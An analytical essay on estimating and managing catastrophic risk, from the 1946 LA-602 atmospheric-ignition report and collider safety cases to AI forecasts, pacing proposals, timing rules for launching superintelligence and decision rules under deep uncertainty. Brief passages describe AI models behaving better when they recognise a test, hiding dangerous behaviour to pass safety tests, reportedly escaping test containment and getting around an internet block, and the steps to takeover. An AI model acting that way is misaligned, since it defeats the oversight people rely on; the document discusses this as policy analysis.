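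Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a full calculation in report LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. The report remained classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

The three physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose. In air that hot, electrons come loose from their atoms, swerve past the nuclei and give off radiation, which escapes. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where the physicists didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell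 as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6.

That safety factor is barely more than the 1.5 that Shanley worked on for civil aircraft, which seems very low when the whole planet is at risk. But the factor is that low only at around a hundred billion degrees. The particles that would spread the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so a ball of air with that radius would have to reach such a temperature all at once. The first bomb released roughly a hundred-millionth of the energy required. The physicists would have been wrong about the danger only if they had made a mistake about the fusion and also an enormous one about the heat.

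They still wrote that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Later measurements suggest that they fuse at most about half as readily as the report assumed, which would roughly double the factor of 1.6. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory ruled out a spreading nuclear fire in the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances.

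Five months before LA-602, Bethe (1946) told the public that atomic bombs were "safe by enormous margins" against igniting air or water. The two documents conflict less than they seem to, because Bethe was discussing the bombs that existed. Those bombs heated the surrounding air to about a million degrees, well below the temperature at the centre of an ordinary star, where nuclear reactions take millions of years.

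Bethe said he trusted the theory because the energies involved were lower than those physicists normally used in the laboratory, and the theory had always worked when they extended it to lower energies. He warned that new phenomena would certainly appear at higher energies, and that any improved bomb would need its own detailed analysis before a test. AI developers always have to extrapolate in the direction he warned about, since each new frontier model is meant to be more capable than any they have studied.

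### Three in a million

The story that the atomic bomb's makers set a numerical risk limit comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in one million. In her account, calculations put the chance slightly lower, so the work went on. With 8.3 billion people alive, that limit would allow about 25,000 expected deaths.

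Bethe denied the story. After a radiation physicist revived it in 1975, he wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus notes that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Horgan also gives a different number, one in three million, which is nine times lower than Buck's.

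In an oral history on Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Compton took the danger seriously enough to make it one of the main arguments for giving the scientists a separate place to work. By the night of the test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether it would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that General Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided that the talk had calmed people's nerves.

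The limit may well have been Compton's own view of what would be tolerable, but the source of the "slightly less" result is much harder to identify. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss and contains no probability of ignition. Converting a factor of 1.6 into a chance of disaster requires some idea of how wrong the physics might be, which nobody had measured.

### When the argument may be wrong

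Bethe's "impossible" means impossible if the physics and the arithmetic are right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for this problem, which is the same one that Hansson's lifeboats guard against. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a flawed argument leaves a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total probability, a thousand times the report's own figure. If a flawed argument would instead leave a one in ten chance of catastrophe, the total is about one in 10,000.

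More than one paper in a thousand may be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from an analysis of medical research, that journals would retract between one and ten papers per thousand if they all received as much scrutiny as the best journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Even very careful people make such mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The yield was 1.9 to 3.8 times their prediction. An error that large would have eliminated LA-602's lowest safety factor if the physicists hadn't also exaggerated the danger.

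A better comparison for extinction is the safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that the collider might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the physicists' estimate of the risk.

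The argument contained a mistake, though it proved harmless in this case. The argument relied partly on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But nobody could have observed anything else, because people exist only where planets have survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the error five years after the collider started running, and their new estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

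*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that the larger collider at CERN in Geneva would cause a black-hole disaster. A number that small describes what a theory implies, not anyone's actual confidence, because the chance of having overlooked something is bound to be far larger.

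The published safety case for CERN's collider was more persuasive than that number because it combined three arguments. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. Even if they didn't, current physics implies that they couldn't lose their electric charge, as a dangerous one would have to. And if that was wrong too, either they would grow too slowly to matter or others like them would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a one in a hundred chance of being flawed, independently of the others, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million.

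A developer can try to build the same kind of case for an AI model, with tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring, and limits on what the model can access. But these measures may not be independent. If a model can recognise when it is being tested and behave better, running ten more similar tests adds little evidence that it is safe.

### What forecasters believe

If the argument behind a risk estimate is flawed, the true risk could be higher or lower. An estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall, but an estimate of 5 percent could change substantially in either direction. Suppose there is an even chance that the reasoning behind the 5 percent is wrong. If the risk would then be 1 percent, the total is 3 percent. If it would then be 20 percent, the total is 12.5 percent. Most published estimates for AI are similar in size to the 5 percent estimate, so the possibility of error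 widens the range in both directions.

These estimates rest on judgement, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues is normal in risk management. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 also had no large statistical trials to rely on, and when doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to use the rough information they have. That is a good reason to listen to experts, but it does not settle how much to trust their numbers.

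In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events over a year or two, debated long-term risks with 80 experts. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. The table shows their median answers.

| Respondents | Event | Median |
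|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38 percent |
| AI experts in the tournament | The same | 3 percent |
| Superforecasters | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 2.1 percent |
| AI experts in the tournament | The same | 12 percent |
| AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5 percent |
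| AI researchers | The same outcome, because people can't control advanced AI | 10 percent |

The superforecasters and experts in the tournament spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, but their estimates of the probability of extinction still differed by a factor of about eight. This gap matters to a government because it affects how much safety spending is justified. With Jones's other baseline figures, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent gives a product ξ × T × W of 1.1, barely above the level at which people should spend nothing on safety, while the experts' 3 percent gives 9.

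The last two rows of the table can't both be accurate estimates of what the same researchers believe. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. AI Impacts put the questions to different groups of respondents, and mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. Because the wording can double the median, the difference between 5 and 10 percent is not a sound basis for choosing a safety margin.

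Answers within the survey also varied widely. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its future, although the invitation didn't present it as a survey about extinction.

### How the forecasts have turned out

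Nobody can check these forecasts of extinction against outcomes, but the same people also predicted how fast AI would improve, and many underestimated it. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. The researchers' answers were also inconsistent. When AI Impacts asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job made up of those tasks.

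The tournament included a question about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that it would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. It happened in July 2025. The experts' forecast was closer, but both groups thought the outcome very unlikely.

Some of the superforecasters are probably too optimistic about extinction as well. A forecaster who gave a low figure because he expected AI to stay weak until late in the century has lost much of his reason for it. But another may have given the same figure because she thinks people would notice a dangerous system and switch it off, however capable it was, and a medal in mathematics has little bearing on that. The experts were less wrong about mathematics, but that doesn't prove they are right about extinction. The record is therefore a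 good reason to distrust the lowest estimates, but it isn't enough to produce better ones.

### The incidents of 2026

Ord and colleagues suggest checking an estimate of a rare disaster's probability against the record of smaller, more common ones. This is possible when the reasoning behind the estimate also predicts how often small accidents should happen. AI began to produce such a record in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents under test reached Hugging Face's real systems, and in September a model got around OpenAI's internet block.

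These incidents are evidence about P(not A), the chance that an argument for safety is flawed, because somebody had believed that the agents would stay inside the test and that the block would hold. Suppose a regulator thought it 80 percent likely that a company's arguments for containment were reliable. She put the chance of a breach within a year at 5 percent if they were reliable and 50 percent if they were not. After one breach, she should think it 71 percent likely that the arguments are unreliable. These numbers are invented, but a breach should raise her estimate whenever breaches are more likely if the arguments are unreliable.

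The incidents are much weaker evidence about P(X | not A), the chance that a failure of this kind ends in extinction. OpenAI was able to halt the training and evaluation of its models afterwards. To cause extinction, a system would have to keep running despite people's efforts to stop it, gain the means to kill or permanently disempower everyone, and use them. Reaching another company's computers might be an early step towards that, but the later steps could be far harder. Similarly, the yield of the Castle Bravo test was a serious surprise and a good reason to distrust the next yield prediction, but it didn't make a bomb any more likely to ignite the atmosphere.

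The incidents also can't be used to calculate a rate, which would require knowing how many comparable tests ended without a breach and how many breaches nobody noticed. The number of known incidents can also rise because companies are looking harder.

### Losing control and what follows

An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe combines at least two judgements: how likely people are to lose control of an advanced system, and how likely that is to end in extinction or something equally permanent. It is much easier to gather evidence about the loss of control. It would happen within years or decades, to systems that developers can study, and they can deliberately provoke smaller versions of it, such as a model evading monitoring in a test.

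Suppose a regulator thinks the chance of losing control is between 5 and 20 percent, and the chance that this would end in extinction is between 1 and 50 percent. Her estimate of the chance of extinction then runs from 0.05 to 10 percent, a 200-fold range. If research established that the chance of losing control was exactly 10 percent, her estimate would still run from 0.1 to 5 percent, a 50-fold range. Most of her uncertainty is about what happens after control is lost, and tests can do little to reduce it.

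What a policymaker needs to know about an AI catastrophe depends on whose losses she counts. If she considers only people alive today, she needs to know whether they would survive and how they would live over the next few decades. If she counts future generations equally, she also needs to know what would become of the world in 2300 and long after. Extinction would settle that question, but human survival under the control of machines would not, because later generations might regain control or might never do so. The AI Impacts survey combined extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question, so someone who thinks one much worse than the other can't tell from its 5 percent estimate how worried to be.

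Even the lowest of these estimates, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, could justify a delay that reduced the risk enough. If six weeks of work halved that risk, it would fall by 0.19 percentage points, or about one in 530. That is more than the one in 1,200 needed to justify a six-week delay on the present-people view, even if a successful launch would end all death.

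## Whether delay makes catastrophe less likely

A longer delay widens the safety margin only if it lowers the total risk, including the risk people face while they wait. A six-week delay would be easy to defend if it halved the risk of extinction, but nobody has shown that six weeks of work would do that.

### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard is danger that builds up with time spent at a level of AI capability. If a model could escape its developer's control, it has another chance to do so every month it stays in use. Step hazard is danger that comes with each advance to a higher level, because a new model may behave in ways nobody expected. Step hazard depends on how far AI advances, not on how long the advance takes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares the two to the dangers of mountaineering, where each day spent high up and each stretch of the climb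 carry a risk.

Suppose AI advances through five levels and spends a year at each, with a hazard of 1 percent for each year and 2 percent for each step. The hazards add up to 15 percent. (The chance of catastrophe is slightly lower, since it can happen only once.) At half speed the total is 20 percent, because AI spends twice as long at each level and still takes five steps. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to make the models safer. If the extra years let them halve both hazards, the total would fall to 10 percent.

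### When to stop waiting

The simplest timing rule treats the launch of superintelligence as one dangerous step. Let x be the chance that a launch now would end in catastrophe. Safety research lowers x at a yearly rate k, and other dangers threaten people at a yearly rate b while they wait. If a successful launch would end those other dangers, the chance of coming through safely after waiting t years is

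e<sup>−bt</sup>(1 − x₀e<sup>−kt</sup>)

where x₀ is the launch risk today. One more year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about kx. It costs about b(1 − x), because a disaster during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. The gain and the cost balance when

x = b/(b + k)

With x at 20 percent, k at 10 percent and b at 1 percent, waiting another year removes about 2 percentage points of catastrophe risk and adds 0.8, so people should wait. Once x has fallen to 9 percent, waiting no longer lowers the overall risk, and they should launch. The table applies the rule to a launch risk that starts at 40 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

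| Yearly danger while waiting (b) | What it could represent | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | Extinction from other causes | 1 percent | 37 years |
| 1 percent | Extinction, with dangerous AI already in use | 9 percent | 15 years |
| 2.5 percent | Ordinary deaths of people now alive | 20 percent | 7 years |

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk from a launch, or even shown that the rate is steady.

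The table does show that two people who agree on every fact about AI could want launch dates 30 years apart because they count different losses. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should use the rate of extinction, and 0.1 percent a year is close to Ord's estimate for causes other than AI. At that rate, waiting 37 years gives a 95 percent chance of success, compared with 79 percent after seven years. Someone who counts only people now alive should use their death rate. The average living person would then have a 39 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch after 37 years, compared with 67 percent after seven.

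Slower research can justify a shorter wait, even for someone who counts all future generations. With b at 0.1 percent and k at 1 percent, she should wait about 150 years. If k is 0.1 percent, the rule gives a cut-off of 50 percent, so she should accept the 40 percent risk and launch immediately, because waiting would expose humanity to other dangers faster than it made the launch safer. This conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that a successful launch ends those dangers. If AI would remove only some of them, she should wait longer.

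### Growth and total risk

A similar argument applies to technology as a whole. A reader's comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* uses Bostrom's image of inventions as balls that humanity draws from an urn, one of which may be black and fatal. Drawing faster would bring out a black ball sooner but wouldn't make the urn more likely to contain one. If all the danger were step hazard of this kind, the speed of progress would not change the total risk.

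When there is also state hazard, faster progress can be safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) gives two reasons why speeding up all technology equally would usually make a man-made catastrophe less likely ever to happen. Humanity would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and it would sooner be rich enough to pay for more safety. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that stagnation isn't safe once any risky technology exists. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

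They allow for exceptions, such as extreme failures of policy. Another exception arises when rushing makes each experiment more dangerous, as a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) explains. Suppose humanity will carry out ten risky experiments, and the hazard from them in a given year grows with the square of the number done that year, so one experiment adds 1 percent and two add 4 percent. Existing technology adds another 1 percent a year until the experiments end. Spreading the experiments evenly over ten years gives a total hazard of 20 percent. Finishing in five years gives 25 percent because of the rush, and taking 20 years also gives 25 percent because the hazard from existing technology lasts longer.

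These results are a good reason to reject general stagnation as a safety policy, but they are much weaker evidence about delaying AI alone. Researchers could keep improving vaccines and reactor safety during a delay to frontier AI, so humanity would keep much of the protection that growth brings. In the same comment, the reader also cites an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, that extra computing power helps people build unsafe AI more than it helps them build safe AI. If he is right, faster growth in computing is dangerous even if growth elsewhere is not.

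### A pause at the last stage

The timing rule assumes that every year of safety research is equally useful. Bostrom expects progress to be much faster once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. He divides the wait into a period before anyone can build such a system and a possible pause between building it and using it widely. In his model, the pause begins with weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fast progress. After several slower years, only basic research remains, and it advances very slowly.

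By Bostrom's figures, people now alive could accept a 97 percent risk of catastrophe rather than never launch the AI system. But in many of his scenarios, even they should pause for months or a few years once the system exists. In some, his advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": they should also hurry through the period before the system exists, so that the more productive period that follows starts sooner.

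Under the timing rule, waiting is worthwhile as long as k is greater than b(1 − x)/x. At a launch risk of 10 percent, someone who counts only people alive now should stop waiting once research cuts the risk by less than 22.5 percent a year. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival should wait until the rate falls below 0.9 percent. Both would wait through the months of rapid progress, so they could agree on a short, late pause but disagree about whether to extend it by decades.

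Bostrom also lets the length of the pause depend on safety tests. The people in charge don't know how dangerous the system is, so they start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. They run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 20 percent of the time.

In Bostrom's model, the average risk starts at 50 percent. Passing one test lowers it to about 20 percent, and passing a second lowers it to about 12 percent, leaving aside the improvement between tests. Such tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They still allow an earlier launch when the results are good and a later one when they are bad, which no fixed delay can do. Bostrom adds that this helps only if decision-makers are willing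 to act on the results. A system that hid its dangerous behaviour would pass far more often than his model assumes.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to Gan, Amodei believes that safety researchers now get much more done than a few years earlier because they have today's models to work with. If so, a month of delay is more useful now than it was then.

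AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, gives four options:

- a temporary halt, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish;
- a limit on the models companies may use for AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier;
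- a ceiling on danger, for example 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

Publication makes the second option easier to enforce. It is hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, but a company has little reason to disguise capabilities work as safety research if its competitors will get the results. The forecasters disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now, but they are confident it should begin by roughly the time AI fully automates software engineering. Their median dates for full automation range from 2027 to 2030.

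They think a well-run risk ceiling would be best because it rewards anything that lowers the danger, such as withdrawing a model that misbehaves. Fixed shares of computing power mainly add time while AI is still fairly weak, when extra time is less useful. But a ceiling depends on subjective estimates of risk. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

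The AI Futures Project itself calls a ceiling of 1 percent a month enormously high. It notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Averaged over the hours in a month, the AI ceiling is nearly 14,000 times as high, and everyone bears the risk.

A monthly ceiling on risk also doesn't limit the total risk. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 42 percent over 18 months and 60 percent over 30. A slower transition under the same ceiling could therefore be more dangerous, unless companies used the extra time to bring their monthly risk well below the ceiling.

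### A ceiling and a deadline

Competition from a rival also limits how much a regulator can slow AI development. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. A regulator might therefore promise both to keep danger below a set ceiling and to delay no advance by more than a year compared with development at full speed.

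Gan, an economist, shows how these promises can conflict. In his model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge S, which lowers both kinds of hazard:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e<sup>−S</sup>

The lab can keep the ceiling only if it has enough knowledge by the time its most dangerous model arrives. If h is that model's state hazard without any safety research, c is the ceiling, and R is the fastest rate at which knowledge can grow, the lab needs at least

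ln(h/c)/R

months. If that is longer than the deadline allows, no policy can keep both promises.

Gan takes his main numbers from an example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of control. He sets the combined ceiling for three companies at about 4.9 percent a month. Without safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, so it would cause a catastrophe after 11 days on average.

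That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. But if safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the task would take more than 34 months. To meet the deadline, safety research must be at least 57 percent as productive as he assumes, and even that leaves no computing power for building the final model.

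In Gan's version of a workable plan, the lab spends a year on safety research alone and then develops its models at the original pace. The lab can do this because its computing power quadruples during that year. Model research that would have taken half of its computing power at the start of the year takes an eighth by the end, and nearly all the rest can go to safety.

This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed example. Customers would get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research were certain to be as productive as Gan assumes, a plan with seven and a half months of initial safety research would also leave an 8 percent risk, and customers would lose about 4 percent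 of that value.

The 75 and 8 percent figures both rest on judgements. The AI Futures Project offered 75 percent only as an example, and guessed that a good safety regime would cut it to about 40 percent. Gan obtained his productivity figure by treating that regime as a 12-month pause at the start. This means he assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. He says explicitly that these numbers are not estimates.

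The plan also depends on lessons from weaker models remaining useful. If half of those lessons stop applying as AI becomes more capable, the plan needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. If the transition is slower, with full-speed development taking 36 months, the minimum research productivity the plan needs falls slightly, to 50 percent of the assumed level, but customers lose 43 percent of five years of services.

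Gan's inequality is more reliable than his percentages. It shows that a regulator can't promise both a low ceiling on risk and a short delay without a lower limit on how productive safety research will be, and nobody has measured such a limit yet.

### Early pauses and late ones

Gan's results appear to contradict Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. In Gan's main example, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months, so a lab can wait at the start with little risk from its existing model. If the lab pauses then for 12 months and moves its research computing to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing becomes harmful after about month 17, because the existing model is very dangerous by then and little of the growth in capability remains.

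If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause moves to about month nine. Pausing then leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start. So the two authors disagree mainly about whether lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. In Gan's examples, this also matters more than the date of the pause, since losing half the knowledge roughly doubles the remaining risk.

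Slowing down can add risk if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, Gan finds that minimum shares for customers and safety raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule requiring AI research to use older models raises it by 16.8 points. Both policies add risk because they keep AI at dangerous levels for longer.

A year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even when nobody learns anything, because the lab's computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one. If fast steps are more dangerous, the burst of progress after a pause could cancel the benefit or make catastrophe more likely. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about an international agreement that leaves many chips unused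 and then collapses.

### Rivals and failed pauses

A delay by one company can raise the total risk even when it makes that company's own launch safer. Suppose the leader's launch has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a delay would cut this to 8 percent, and a less careful rival's launch has a 20 percent chance. The delay lowers the total risk only if it gives the rival less than a one-in-six chance of launching first. A leader six months ahead could probably meet that condition if it delayed by six weeks, but not if it delayed by a year.

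The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why a national slowdown might still be worthwhile. First, American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing ahead may give China the same systems shortly afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could lengthen America's effective lead. Second, China might also choose to slow down for its own safety. The forecasters think an international agreement could gain years or decades, whereas America acting alone could gain about one year.

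Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading AI developer uses its own lead to take precautions, since the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Government bans and treaties can last longer but have more ways to fail. A ban that exempts the military could move AI into secret programmes with weaker oversight. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require a control system that drifts towards totalitarian rule. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help.

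A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to someone who means to swim but backs away from the cold water every time. These are possibilities, not forecasts, and a pause with a fixed end and inspections would avoid several of them. Still, they show that we can't assess a policy of "delay" without knowing who would delay, for how long, and what would happen afterwards.

### A speed limit that adapts

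A regulator doesn't have to choose one date in advance. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that can learn about a technology by using it more widely or by waiting. The company may learn more from wider use, but that can't be undone, whereas waiting is safer but postpones the benefits. The company may also know more than the regulator, and it wants to expand use more than is best for society, for instance because others would bear much of the harm.

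Suppose a technology at full scale is worth 100 if it is safe and −300 if it is dangerous, and a regulator puts the chance of danger at 20 percent. Allowing full scale now has an expected value of 20. She could instead allow a tenth of that scale for a year, which would reveal whether the technology is dangerous. If it is safe, the delay reduces its value from 100 to 91. If it is dangerous, the harm is limited to 30. The trial has an expected value of 66.8, so she should set a low limit now and raise it only if the trial shows that the technology is safe.

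Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit of this kind gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company might learn and however strongly it favours expansion. The regulator lets the company expand the technology without penalty as far as she would on her own information. If a company that is keen to expand still stays below the limit, its reasons for caution are good reasons for society too. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator never has reason to abandon halfway. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) had recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a strict quota on experiments.

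The guarantee holds even if the regulator is ignorant about the company, but she must start with a probability that the technology is harmful. In the example, she should choose the trial if that probability is 20 percent and allow full-scale use immediately if it is 1 percent. Estimates of the danger from AI differ by at least that much, and the theorem doesn't determine which one she should use. The model also leaves out rivals who might ignore the limit.

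## What different decision rules choose under deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, a regulator may have no starting probability of danger, or her advisers may give her several different ones. Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without a single agreed probability. People who agree on every figure can still reach different decisions if they use different rules.

Suppose a regulator can allow the launch of an advanced AI system now, in two years or in twenty. She considers three scenarios: the danger is low, high but greatly reduced by safety research, or high and hardly reduced by it. The table gives invented figures for the total chance of an existential catastrophe, in percent, including the other dangers that build up during the wait.

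| Option | Low danger | High danger, safety work pays | High danger, safety work barely pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Two-year delay | 2 | 5 | 38 |
| Twenty-year delay | 10 | 12 | 30 |

Each option is the best one in exactly one scenario. The next table applies five standards to these figures.

| Rule and what it compares | Launch now | Two years | Twenty years | Choice |
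|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value: average risk if the scenarios are equally likely | 27 | 15 | 17.3 | Two years |
| Maximin: largest risk | 40 | 38 | 30 | Twenty years |
| Minimax regret: largest shortfall from the best option | 35 | 8 | 9 | Two years |
| Satisficing: scenarios with a risk of 10 percent or less | 1 | 2 | 1 | Two years |
| Satisficing: scenarios with a risk of 30 percent or less | 1 | 2 | 3 | Twenty years |

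### Expected value and imprecise credences

Equal weights are only one possibility, and someone who wants any of the three answers can get it by choosing the weights. If the regulator is 98 percent sure that the danger is low and splits the remaining 2 percent evenly between the other two scenarios, launching now has the lowest expected risk, at 1.8 percent. If she gives a 60 percent probability to the scenario where safety work barely helps and 20 percent to each of the others, the twenty-year delay has the lowest expected risk, at 22.4 percent.

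A regulator with imprecise credences considers a range of weights. If her range includes all these examples, no option is best throughout, and under the maximality rule she may choose any of them. But even weak limits on the weights can settle the choice. If she assumes only that the scenario where safety work is effective has a probability of at least 3 percent, and the one where it barely helps at most 45 percent, the two-year delay has the lowest expected risk on every set of weights she allows.

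When the range is too wide for that, *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) objects to letting her choose freely. It compares the range to a committee in which each member holds one set of probabilities. Under the maximality rule, an immediate launch is permissible if a single member favours it, even if all the others think it disastrous. The opposite rule, under which an option is permissible only if every member ranks it first, would leave her with no permissible option.

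She could instead use the Hurwicz rule, which gives some weight to the most pessimistic member and the rest to the most optimistic. If she allows every possible set of weights, the expected risk ranges from 1 to 40 percent for launching now, from 2 to 38 percent for a two-year delay, and from 10 to 30 percent for a twenty-year delay. Under the rule, she should launch now if the most pessimistic member gets less than a third of the weight, wait two years if it gets between a third and a half, and wait twenty years if it gets more than half.

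Mogensen and Thorstad object that this rule gives no weight to anyone in the middle of the committee. In the table, the main advantage of the two-year delay is that it cuts the risk from 40 to 5 percent where safety work is effective. If it cut the risk only to 35 percent, the Hurwicz rule would give the same answers, because 35 still lies between the extremes of 2 and 38.

### Ambiguity aversion

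Giving the pessimist more than half the weight is a form of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because black would have to be less likely than red in the first case and more likely in the second. In both cases, these people prefer the bet with known odds.

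An ambiguity-averse regulator has some reason to prefer the twenty-year delay, since its risk varies least. But if the danger turns out to be low, she will have accepted a 10 percent risk of catastrophe when she could have had 1 percent. Ambiguity aversion also doesn't always favour waiting. If nobody could say what rivals would do during a long delay, the delay could easily have the widest range of risk.

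The regulator can also reduce the ambiguity without choosing exact probabilities. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, suggest using simple rankings to restrict the probabilities, then guarding against the worst case they still allow. Suppose she judges that the scenario where safety work barely helps is no more likely than either of the others. The highest expected risk is then 40 percent for launching now, 17.3 percent for waiting twenty years and 15 percent for waiting two. This changes the cautious choice from waiting twenty years to waiting two.

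### The case for minimax regret

To apply minimax regret, the regulator first finds the lowest available risk in each scenario. These are 1, 5 and 30 percent. She subtracts them from each option's risks to get its regrets. Launching now has regrets of 0, 35 and 10 percentage points, the two-year delay 1, 0 and 8, and the twenty-year delay 9, 7 and 0. She chooses the two-year delay because its largest regret, 8 points, is the smallest of the three.

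This rule takes account of mistakes in both directions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes both kinds of error for a proposed treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. Humanity may die out if governments wrongly refuse to sign, while governments that wrongly sign forgo medical, scientific and economic benefits and may fall behind countries that ignore the treaty. Someone who compares only the worst outcomes ignores the second kind of error unless it also leads to the worst outcome.

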